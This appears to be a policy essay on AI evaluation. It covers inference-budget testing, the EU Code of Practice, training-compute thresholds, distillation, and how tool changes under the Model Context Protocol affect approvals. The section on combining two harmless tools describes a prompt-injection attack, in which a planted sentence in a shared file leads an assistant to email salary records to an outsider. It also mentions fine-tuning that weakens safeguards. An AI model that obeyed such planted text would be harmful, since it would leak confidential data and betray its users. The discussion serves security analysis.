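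Evaluators could save money by testing at small budgets and extending the curve, but AISI treats the reliability of such predictions as an open question. Even if the straight-line pattern holds, its slope is hard to measure. Suppose the 100 runs in the example each covered a different task. Ten of them succeeded between 1 million and 10 million tokens, a gain of 10 points with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. Starting from 30% at 10 million tokens, the model would then reach 35% between about 20 million and 180 million tokens. If the curve instead flattens at 33%, the model will never reach 35%.

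### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes additional duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups for its safety and security chapter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow the Code or show that they comply in another way, and the European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

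The Code's main rule on elicitation, in Appendix 3.2, requires developers to use techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", "such as by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If an attacker could plausibly spend 32 million tokens on a task, a test that stops at 10 million does not meet this standard. Developers must also match the expected use of the model, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

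Other provisions support the rule:

- Recital (b) includes "the computing resources available at inference time" among the things that a risk assessment should consider, as far as developers can reasonably foresee them.
- Appendix 3.4 gives evaluation teams a right to "adequate compute budgets, including to allow for sufficiently long model evaluation runs".
- Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that takes account of uncertainties such as "under-elicitation of model evaluations".
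- Measure 7.3 requires developers to report to the EU's AI Office "how the model was elicited" and how scores compare "across the evaluation settings".
- Measure 7.6 lists an "increase in inference compute" among the changes that can require an updated report.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers test-time compute, harnesses and tools much more explicitly than one might expect from a document written in mid-2025, but it sets no minimum number of tokens and does not require tests at several budgets. It relies instead on the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. AISI has published evidence that tests with small budgets can miss capabilities, so a developer would now find it hard to defend a single such test as state of the art, at least for cybersecurity.

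The Code requires each signatory to write a safety framework and set its own risk tiers in it. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". The framework must also set *trigger points* for additional, lighter tests, and a developer may define these in terms of inference compute. But a tier such as "solves 35% of these tasks" is incomplete without a budget. The model in the invented example is below that tier at 10 million tokens and above it at 100 million, so a developer could keep it below the tier by testing it with a smaller budget. To prevent this, a framework would have to state the token budget, the number of attempts and the harness along with the score.

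McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources, including papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. They found that 42 gave no token limit and more than half did not give the number of independent runs per task. Many of these sources report ordinary benchmark results, so the findings don't show whether developers disclose more in confidential safety reports. But a customer or outside researcher who sees only the published score often can't tell whether the model failed or ran out of budget.

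### Choosing a budget and reporting uncertainty

As with effort settings and harnesses, the right budget depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator comparing models over time should test every model at the same set of budgets, and one advising a customer should test at the budget the customer will use. To show that a model cannot help with something dangerous, the evaluator should start from what a capable attacker could afford and allow for falling prices.

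The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in its rules on protecting model weights, describes one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with a budget of up to €1 million. At AISI's average cost, €100,000 would pay for about 10,000 runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each. Ordinary evaluations don't include 10,000 attempts at a task, so the evaluator has to run a smaller test and add a safety margin.

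The next step is to check whether the score is still rising at the largest budget. McFadyen and colleagues use the gain from the last doubling:

growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The curve counts as flat if it grows by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, the last doubling must have added less than 0.3 points. This rule is very sensitive in small tests. With five runs of the 32-step network exercise, one additional step in one run adds 0.6 points to the average, which is enough to classify the curve as rising. Such a step is weak evidence of a rise, and its absence is equally weak evidence of a plateau.

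It therefore also helps to look at individual tasks. AISI is trying to define a *minimum informative budget* by checking whether raising the budget still lets a model solve harder tasks than before. If it does, or if many failed runs ended at the cap, the evaluator should report the score as a lower bound. Before extrapolating the curve, an evaluator can test the method by using results up to 10 million tokens to predict those already measured at 50 million.

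The report should also show how much chance could have affected the score. Repeated runs on the same task reduce this uncertainty less than new tasks do. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of 500 runs, five on each of 100 tasks. If all the runs were independent, the 95% range would be about 26% to 34%. But if the model always solves 30 of the tasks and never solves the other 70, the repeats add no information, and the range for similar tasks is about 21% to 39%. AISI accounts for this with a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws random tasks, and random runs within them, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of 1,000 such scores shows how uncertain the original estimate is.

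A success rate measured from a few attempts is uncertain, even at a large budget. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company network exercise in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The 95% ranges for their true success rates are about 26% to 88% and 7% to 65%, so it isn't clear from these attempts that Mythos is better. A model that fails a dangerous task in all five of five attempts could still have a true success rate of 45%.

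## Whether inference defeats training-compute thresholds

Testing a model with several budgets and a good harness takes money and skilled people, so regulators need a cheaper way to decide which models to test. Several laws use training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. If users can make up for less training compute by using more at inference, these laws may leave out models as capable as the ones they cover.

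### The rules

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, gives the same figure.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the training-compute threshold, which may be before training begins. The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is weaker than its training compute suggests, but it has to supply the evidence. The compute total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private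 training data, but not the computation customers use when they run the finished model.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it. According to Ord, California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, together with a revenue test, to decide which companies must meet its transparency requirements. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

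### Ord's argument

Toby Ord made the case against such thresholds in February 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). His argument runs as follows:

1. The laws use training compute as a proxy for how capable a model is, and therefore how dangerous it might be.
2. Extra inference makes a model more capable without adding to its training compute.
3. With enough inference, a model below the threshold can therefore match one above it, and the threshold no longer separates the models that need scrutiny from those that don't.

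To estimate the size of the effect, he offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, is given 10,000 times its usual inference (four orders of magnitude), it performs like one trained with 10^(24 + 4 × 0.7), or 10^26.8 FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷. If the gains stop after two orders of magnitude, the model performs like one trained with 10^25.4 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below the American ones.

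The figure of 0.7 is near the middle of the range that Ord takes from Epoch AI's analysis, and the result for the same model varies a lot across that range:

| Useful extra inference | Each order worth 0.5 | Each order worth 0.7 | Each order worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10²⁵ | 10^25.4 | 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 times | 10²⁶ | 10^26.8 | 10²⁸ |

A model trained with slightly less compute than a threshold can match one trained at the threshold by using a little more inference, under almost any exchange rate between the two. By Ord's rule, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP reaches the equivalent of 10²⁵ with only 16% more inference. Some models below any threshold will match some above it, so the dispute is about how far below the threshold a model can start and still catch up.

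In February 2025 Ord wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach", but by October he said only that it complicates the use of thresholds, and that regulators need not abandon them.

### Where the gains stop

The second premise is true for many tasks, but the conclusion also requires the gains to continue for long enough. Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau. He cites OpenAI's o3 as evidence that developers are overcoming this, since it used 10,000 times as much computation on the ARC-AGI puzzles as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

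That comparison is weaker than it looks, because o3 and o1-mini are different models. On the chart he reproduces, o1-mini and o1-preview scored between 8% and 13%, o1 between 25% and 32%, and o3 between 76% and 88%. The biggest increases came from changing the model, while giving o1 or o3 more computation added at most 12 points.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's argument on published results from four benchmarks. He did the work on a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that advocates compute thresholds. He grouped results by the number of tokens the models had written and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores levelled off at high token counts for models from every period, though generally at higher counts for newer models. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token count.

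These plateaus are averages over different models, so they don't show that any one model had stopped improving. The benchmarks are also mostly questions that need far fewer tokens than a long agent task. In McFadyen and colleagues' simulated network attack, some individual models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that he also leaves out repeated sampling with a checker. A plateau in the length of a single answer therefore doesn't mean that a small model has reached its limit in programming or formal mathematics.

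### A second estimate of the exchange rate

Ruiloba Portilla reports that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders more inference, so each order of inference would be worth 0.71 orders of training, almost exactly Ord's figure. His token counts, however, imply a value of about 0.86. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300, a ratio of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

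At that rate, two orders of magnitude more inference would raise the 10²⁴ model to 10^25.7, and four would raise it to 10^27.4. The smaller model probably also uses less computation per token, which would make the exchange more favourable. The 0.86 figure comes from one score on one benchmark, and the training figures for many commercial models are outside estimates, so it would be unwise to prefer it to 0.7. But the correction slightly strengthens Ord's argument, although Ruiloba Portilla presents his results as weakening it.

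The rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-120b with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with about a ninth as much compute. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. On a benchmark of tool use in customer service, the smaller model gained more. Each comparison uses only the lowest and highest effort settings, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the larger model tended to gain more on the harder benchmarks. If that holds generally, then on the difficult tasks that regulators worry about most, extra inference is a poorer substitute for training compute.

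### Who can afford it

High costs would protect a threshold if nobody could afford to raise a small model to the level of a large one. Forethought approximates the total computation for a model's lifetime as

total = N × D + post-training + d × N × I

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers and I the number of tokens per answer. The first term is pretraining and the last is use. A developer that raises I tenfold for every answer raises the last term tenfold. If it instead trains with ten times as much compute, the usual way of doing so makes the model about three times as large, and each answer costs about three times as much.

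Whether it is better to train a larger model or use more inference therefore depends heavily on how many answers someone needs. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would have about 91 billion weights. At two operations per weight per token, an answer of 10 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training a model with 10^26.8 FLOP takes as much computation as about 350 million such answers. Training the larger model would soon take less computation overall for a company with millions of daily users, but not for someone who wants a hundred answers.

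As with stolen weights, the cost of inference does little to stop an attacker who needs answers to only a few valuable questions. Against that attacker, a threshold based on training compute exempts models it should cover.

### Whether training compute still predicts capability

The first premise is that training compute is a proxy for capability, and a proxy can be useful without being exact. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how well this proxy works after post-training. They used about 5,000 existing test results for open models and added more than 2,000 of their own. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute.

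They then checked whether performance limits estimated from earlier models still held for later ones. On four of the benchmarks, at most about 4% of the newer models exceeded the limit, compared with an expected 2%. In mathematics, however, the limit kept rising. Better post-training got more from the same pretraining, so models under a fixed training-compute threshold could reach greater mathematical ability each year.

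This supports thresholds as a rough guide, but it does not test Ord's second premise. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested every model with a standard procedure and related the scores to training compute alone, without varying the inference budget. They estimate that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can reach 42% on GPQA. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the best models with roughly that much training reach 70% on GPQA Diamond if they generate enough text. The two figures come from different models and test procedures, so the whole gap can't be attributed to inference, but 42% is clearly not the most that such a model can achieve.

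A threshold might serve two purposes. The first is to find the most advanced models. Inference scaling interferes with this less than the exchange rate suggests, because a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can use extra inference too. If it gains as much as a model trained with less compute, it stays ahead. The European Commission interprets "high impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models and expects the necessary level to rise over time.

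The other purpose of a threshold is to identify every model that could give real help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. The ability needed for this doesn't rise when the leading models improve. As people learn to use more inference, smaller models will reach it, and the greater ability of larger models won't make the smaller ones less dangerous. Ord's argument is much stronger against a threshold used for this purpose.

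### The example of DeepSeek-R1

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as a real case of the problem. He puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and says that it matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. If both claims are right, a model below the threshold performed as well as one of the leading models of its time.

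But the example doesn't show that inference made up for a lack of training. Both R1 and o1 reason at length, so R1 did not catch up by using a method that o1 lacked. R1's reinforcement learning also counts towards its training compute. Its efficiency could come from better algorithms, data or post-training. Isolating the effect of inference would require comparing R1 with a model that had more training and a smaller token budget.

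Algorithmic progress alone would eventually make a fixed training-compute threshold miss capable models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites research suggesting that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today would match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP two and a half years ago. R1 is better evidence for this effect than for the claim that inference defeats thresholds, and the effect would occur even if models used no more tokens at inference.

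### A first filter and the models it misses

The usual defence of training-compute thresholds is that they only have to select models for closer examination. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that regulators should treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and update it regularly. Training compute suits this purpose because regulators can state it as a number and verify it afterwards, and because the high cost of reaching the threshold keeps universities and small companies from facing the extra scrutiny.

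An inference budget has few of these advantages. It depends on the user, it can change from one question to the next, and nobody knows it when training begins. A law that set one threshold for training and inference combined could cover a model when one customer uses it but not when another does. As Forethought puts it, the law would then regulate dangerous uses instead of dangerous objects.

The filter defence works well when the threshold catches a harmless model, because the developer can present evidence and the regulator can exempt it. Inference scaling causes the opposite error, where a capable model stays below the threshold and so does not trigger a closer review. The defence therefore succeeds only if the regulator has another way to bring such models under review.

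Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Recital 111 gives examples of these criteria, including a model's number of users, its "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". In its answers on AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation and refers to point (e) of the annex. The criteria also include evaluations of capability, so a test with a large inference budget could presumably support a designation.

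The Commission can therefore designate a smaller model partly because of its autonomy and tools, as long as it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the leading models. But it has to identify the model first, and according to the guidelines, the duty to notify arises only from training compute or from certain modifications of a model already above the threshold. A developer whose model becomes dangerous only with heavy inference has no duty to report it under these rules. If the Commission designates the model, the additional obligations begin when it informs the developer, which may be long after release.

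Designation also can't cover a model that is well behind the leaders but still good enough to help an attacker, because the law requires a designated model to be equivalent to the most advanced ones. If the leading models keep improving, a small model could become capable of causing serious harm with heavy inference and still fall short of that standard.

Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. A law could cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP and, among those above 10²⁴, only the ones trained to reason at length. This distinction would have been useful when few models reasoned, but most leading models and many small ones are now trained this way, so in practice the law would come close to having a single threshold of 10²⁴. Ord also suggests relying more on tests of capability with large inference budgets, which he notes EU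 law allows but SB 53 does not.

Some proposals would ban training runs above a threshold instead of using it as a filter. According to Ruiloba Portilla, MIRI's governance team wants an international agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². Under a ban, the threshold itself has to keep dangerous capabilities from appearing. If a permitted model can gain the equivalent of one or two orders of magnitude of training compute through inference, the limit would have to be lower by the same factor to provide the same protection.

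### When someone else changes the model

A customer who retrains a model may create something that the original developer never tested. The EU therefore needs a rule for when the customer takes on a developer's obligations, and here too it uses training compute. Under the guidelines, this happens when a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indication of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same fraction and says most fine-tuning will fall below it.

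If the customer doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

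A run of TTT-Discover, at about 400 million tokens with gpt-oss-120b, shows how far most test-time training falls below the line. According to Ruiloba Portilla, only 5.1 billion of that model's 117 billion weights are active for any one token. The calculation is then:

- generating the attempts takes about 2 × 5.1 billion × 400 million = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP;
- training on them takes at most about 6 × 5.1 billion × 400 million = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

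The total is about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla cites Epoch AI's estimate that training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the run uses about three millionths of the original compute. A customer would need about 100,000 such runs to reach a third of the original compute, which would cost about $50 million at $500 each. Reaching the lower substitute figure, a third of 10²³ FLOP, would still take about 2,000 runs.

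The rule suits its main purpose of sparing ordinary customers a developer's paperwork. The European Commission chose a relative figure because a larger model takes more computation to learn from a given amount of new data. It also explains that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the change in risk from a modification above that figure, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

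However, compute is a poor measure of how much a small update changes a model. In tests by Antonelli and colleagues, a few training steps were enough to weaken safeguards. With Guidance-TTT, the customer trains only the small model and does not modify the large one. The guidelines can still cover such cases, because the one-third compute threshold is only indicative and the test is whether the model has changed significantly. But a customer who checks only the compute figure will conclude that it has no new obligations.

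### Turning temporary gains into permanent ones

A developer can make the gains from extra inference last by recording what a model produces with a lot of inference compute, then training a model to produce the same outputs with little. Ord calls the first step *amplification* and the second *distillation*.

Suppose a model solves each of a million problems 10% of the time. With 20 attempts and a perfect checker, it solves 88% of them. The developer keeps the correct solutions and trains the model on them. If the model then solves similar problems half the time, three attempts give a user about the same success rate as 20 did before. The developer can also repeat the process, starting from the improved model and choosing harder problems.

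DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how far this can go. Ord describes the cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests likely moves and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search program calls the network thousands of times to explore what might follow, which produces better moves than the network's first suggestions.
3. After 25,000 games played in this way, training adjusts the network so that its first suggestions are closer to the moves the search chose and its estimates are closer to the actual results.
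4. The search starts again with the improved network.

The network began with random weights. After 72 hours, the system won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, with an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional. Distillation had therefore made much of the skill permanent, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

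In Go, the rules determine who has won, so the training data includes a reliable result for every game. Language models have comparable checks in mathematics and programming but not in most other work. When correct attempts are rare, most of the solutions that an imperfect checker accepts may be wrong, and the next model will learn from them. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet shown developers using the full repeated cycle successfully with language models, and he took this as a reason for doubt. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are improving, because models are getting smaller for a given amount of training and the cost of running them is falling quickly. These trends make the data cheaper to produce, but they don't show that the cycle works.

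A single round is already useful, and the EU's rules count much of the computation involved. When a developer generates private training data, the guidelines count the computation for all the samples, even those it throws away. In the example, suppose the model is the one with 91 billion weights and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. Generating 20 million attempts takes about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, and training on the correct tenth takes about 1.1 × 10²². The developer's total rises by about 5%, from 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model remains far below the threshold even though it has become much better at these problems.

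Larger reinforcement learning runs can exceed the threshold by themselves. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4. He estimates that the reinforcement learning took roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold.

The guidelines also contain two exceptions. A developer need not count the computation that produced publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text. When a small model learns from a larger one, the developer need not count the larger model's training. A student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on the answers of a teacher trained with 10²⁶ therefore stays below the threshold, provided that generating the answers doesn't take too much computation. Caparelli Piochi treats this as a separate way round the threshold and suggests that developers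 disclose where a model's training data came from. It may well be a more serious problem than extra inference, because users of the student get the benefit without paying for that inference, and evidence from small models suggests that training on a stronger model's solutions can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

A developer might also keep its strongest model for itself and use it only to train others. Ord warns that outsiders may then know little about the most capable systems, because the EU's obligations apply when a company places a model on the market. The guidelines narrow this gap somewhat by treating a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service for others. It is uncertain whether this covers a model used only to train other models, since the Act also exempts models used only for research and development before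 release.

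## Whether an approval still holds when the tools change

Connecting a model to a company's email lets the system read and send messages that it could not before, but it uses no training compute, which is the EU's main indicator of a significant modification. *Dynamic tool use* means using tools that people, or the agent itself, find, add, change or write while the system is running. If a regulator, a developer or a customer's security team approved the system before it had those tools, it isn't obvious what the approval still covers.

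### How an agent gets new tools

The usual way to connect tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP *server* is a program that offers one or more tools, such as a database search. The application that runs the model, known as the *host*, contains a *client* that communicates with the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes the exchange:

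1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns the list, with a name, a description and a definition of the accepted inputs for each tool.
3. The model reads these, chooses a tool and writes the inputs.
4. The client sends the request, the server runs the tool, and the client passes the result back to the model.

The model needs no training on a new tool, because it reads the tool's description at the time of use. A server may change its tool list at any time and should then notify the clients that have asked for such notices. Under the July 2026 revision, every tool list also carries a suggested lifetime, during which a client can rely on its stored copy (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). With the five-minute lifetime used in the specification's example, a client that fetched the list at 10:00 might learn at 10:05 about a tool that the supplier added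 at 10:01. The model can then start using the tool without any action by the model's developer.

Products differ in how they handle changes to a server's tool list. A thread titled *MCP*, on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, contains a complaint that the editor ignored change notices mid-session. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, by Sørnes and Zubiaga, describes a change that makes another editor, Zed, reload the tools automatically. The list can also differ between customers, because a server may offer more tools to an account with wider permissions. However, the current specification forbids a server from changing the list for one connection as a side effect of an earlier request. This appears to rule out one design from the Cursor thread, in which a server starts with a single tool and reveals the rest once the user or the agent opts in.

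Online catalogues such as Glama are one source of new servers and list thousands of them. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that these catalogues usually sort whole servers into broad categories, which don't show what each tool does. People do most of the searching, but an agent that can run commands could also find and install a server, since installation may take only one command.

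A customer can add tools by connecting an account, without waiting for the model's developer to offer the connection. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) notes that someone published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar tool four months later, and OpenAI followed four months after that. An agent can also write a program, save it and run it again on a later task.

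### How many tools there are and what they change

Stein, a researcher at AISI and Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. He sorted them into *perception* tools, which read data, *reasoning* tools, which analyse it, and *action* tools, which change something outside the model, such as by sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period. Most of them support tasks with moderate consequences, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing quickly.

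Use is also concentrated in general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer. These make up 14% of the tools but 45% of the downloads.

These figures are better evidence about what developers are trying out than about what companies run every day. Stein estimates use from downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. A download shows that someone installed a server, but not whether an agent ever called its tools, and servers that run remotely may need no download. Stein also didn't track changes within individual servers, so his data show how quickly new tools appear but not how often a tool changes after someone has approved it.

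The number of tools has probably grown since February. Developers download the Model Context Protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the protocol's announcement of its July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at over 400 million and says it has quadrupled this year.

### The argument against relying on an approval

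The case against treating an approval as a limit on the deployed system has four premises:

1. An approval covers a system as someone described it, including its tools.
2. What the system can do depends on its tools.
3. The tools can change without the developer doing anything.
4. Nobody tests the system again after each change.

The approval therefore doesn't limit what the deployed system can do. Caparelli Piochi similarly argues that safety tests done before release go out of date because they use fixed inference budgets, and adds that deploying models as agents makes the problem worse.

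An approval can specify what a system may do instead of naming its tools. For example, it could let the system read company files and draft messages but not send anything outside the company. A new tool for reading spreadsheets would fit this approval, but one for sending external email would not. The argument that an approval stops holding when the tools change is therefore much stronger for approvals that list products than for those that limit access.

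An agent's capability generally depends on its tools, as the results with different harnesses showed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) goes further and places that capability in the surrounding software as much as in the model. But many individual tools make no difference, so changing the tool list doesn't always change capability. For example, an agent that already has one weather service gains almost nothing from a second.

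Adding tools can make an agent less reliable. According to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), existing software usually puts the full definition of every tool into the model's context, which leaves less room for the task. If each definition takes 250 tokens, 400 tools take 100,000 tokens before the agent starts work. An approval based on the agent's reliability could therefore stop being valid after someone adds hundreds of harmless tools, even if the agent never uses them.

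### Lists of permitted tools

The host can keep a list of permitted tools and show the model only those, whatever the server offers, so somebody at the company has to approve each addition. In a system with such a list, the third premise is false for new tools.

However, a list of names doesn't determine what the tools do. Tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers can use the same name, and the specification warns against relying on a server's name to tell it apart from others. A careful company would record the server's address and the full definition of each tool, and block the tool if either changes. Even this wouldn't detect a change that a supplier makes to the program on its own computers without changing the definition.

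| Change | Who makes it | Would a list of permitted tools catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A connected server offers a new tool | Tool supplier | Yes |
| A tool's description changes | Tool supplier | Only if the company recorded the full definition |
| The program behind a tool changes | Tool supplier | Often not, if the server is remote |
| Someone connects a new account | Customer | Yes, if the list covers accounts as well as tools |
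| The agent writes and saves a program | Agent | No, if an approved tool can run it |

The company also has to know which tools its agents are using. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested software that looks for unapproved agents on company computers. The software reads only the settings in a user's profile, so it misses servers named in a file inside a project's code folder.

A tool's description may also understate its access. According to documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a server on a user's own computer runs with that user's permissions. A tool accurately listed as a notebook could therefore read any file the user can open, unless the company restricts it separately.

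### Two harmless tools

Approving tools one at a time can also miss risks that arise only when tools are combined, even if every description is correct. Suppose an office assistant can read the company's shared files but can show them only to its user, who could open them anyway. A second assistant can send email to anyone but has access only to what its user types. A security team tests both and finds that neither can reveal the company's confidential files to an outsider. If the company then gives both tools to one assistant, that assistant can email confidential salary records to an outsider.

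The assistant might do this by mistake, or because someone tricked it. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in a document they are reading. An attacker could put a sentence in a shared file telling the assistant to find the salary records and send them to a particular address.

A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog discusses this danger, which Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". It requires an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. The two tools in the example can meet all three conditions, because the shared folder holds both the private data and the attacker's file. The post cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code.

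As the post explains, the risk depends on the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. A tool that searches email isn't safe or dangerous by itself. This makes it difficult to approve tools by list when there are many of them. With 300 tools there are 44,850 possible pairs, and testing each tool separately covers none of them.

### Testing by class of permission

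Nobody needs to test 44,850 pairs if most tools are alike in what they let an agent do. A company could sort its tools into five classes of permission:

- reading private data;
- reading material from outside;
- changing internal records;
- sending information outside;
- running programs.

Five classes of tools have only 31 possible combinations, and an evaluator looking for the worst an agent could do can concentrate on the largest combination the company allows. If the test uses the most powerful tool available in each class, the result should still apply when the company swaps one email service for another. This is the best answer to the fourth premise, because most changes then don't require a new test.

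Current practice falls well short of this. The Model Context Protocol post reports that most clients trust a server once it is installed and make no further distinctions. The nearest thing to a permission class in common use is the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users have switched on.

Class testing also depends on putting each tool in the right class. Servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, and clients are supposed to treat an unlabelled tool as destructive. But a tool labelled read-only can still delete files, so clients must not trust labels from an untrusted server.

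Independent classification is better, though not perfect. Stein used a language model to sort tools into perception, reasoning and action. Human reviewers agreed with the model 81% of the time on this, and 72% of the time on whether a server was general-purpose. Some of these disagreements would make no difference to safety. But if even 5% of the tools that a company believes to be read-only can change something, a set of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one that can.

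Two tools in the same class can also differ greatly in scale. One might open a single named file while another searches a million files in a few seconds, or send ten messages a day while another sends ten thousand. A class therefore needs limits on quantity as well as on the type of action. Otherwise, a test with the weaker tool will provide little evidence about the stronger one.

Regulators could use classes of tools to decide when to test models again. Stein's project included a trial with the UK's financial authorities, which monitored public tools for making transactions. A regulator that saw a type of tool spreading quickly could test leading models with it before most companies had connected it. This would work less well for private tools, which don't appear in public collections.

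### A code interpreter with network access

Both lists and classes work poorly for a *code interpreter*, a tool that runs programs the model writes. It is a single entry on a list of permitted tools, but if it has network access, the model can write a few lines of code to use any online service that accepts requests from software, including maps, translation, shopping and messaging. Withholding a separate tool for one of these services therefore makes little difference.

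The interpreter can also use new services as soon as other people put them online. The company, the model's developer and the interpreter's supplier do not have to change anything, and comparing the tool list with last month's would show no difference.

An interpreter still can't do everything, because many services require an account. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can read a user's Google Drive files only through a dedicated tool, a browser if the user provides a login, or a program if the user provides an access key. A narrow tool often comes with the credentials it needs, but an interpreter can use only those that someone has given it or left where its programs can find them.

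A useful approval of a code interpreter would describe the files it can read, the network addresses it can reach and the accounts it can use. An interpreter that can reach only one internal database is a fairly narrow tool. With open network access and a manager's passwords, it can do most of what the manager can do on a computer, and no practical set of tests could cover more than a small part of that. There is then little reason to rely on the approval, even though the list of tools has not changed.

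The written description also has to match the system's actual access. In 2026, some AI systems under test had real internet access that their operators had not intended, so even specialists can be wrong about what a system can reach.

Companies have practical reasons to choose interpreters anyway. One interpreter uses much less of the model's context than hundreds of tool definitions, and a program can process a large result so the model doesn't have to read all of it. As agents take on more varied work, short lists of broad tools will probably replace long lists of narrow ones. The shorter lists will be easier to read, but an evaluator will learn less from them.

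### Programs that the agent keeps

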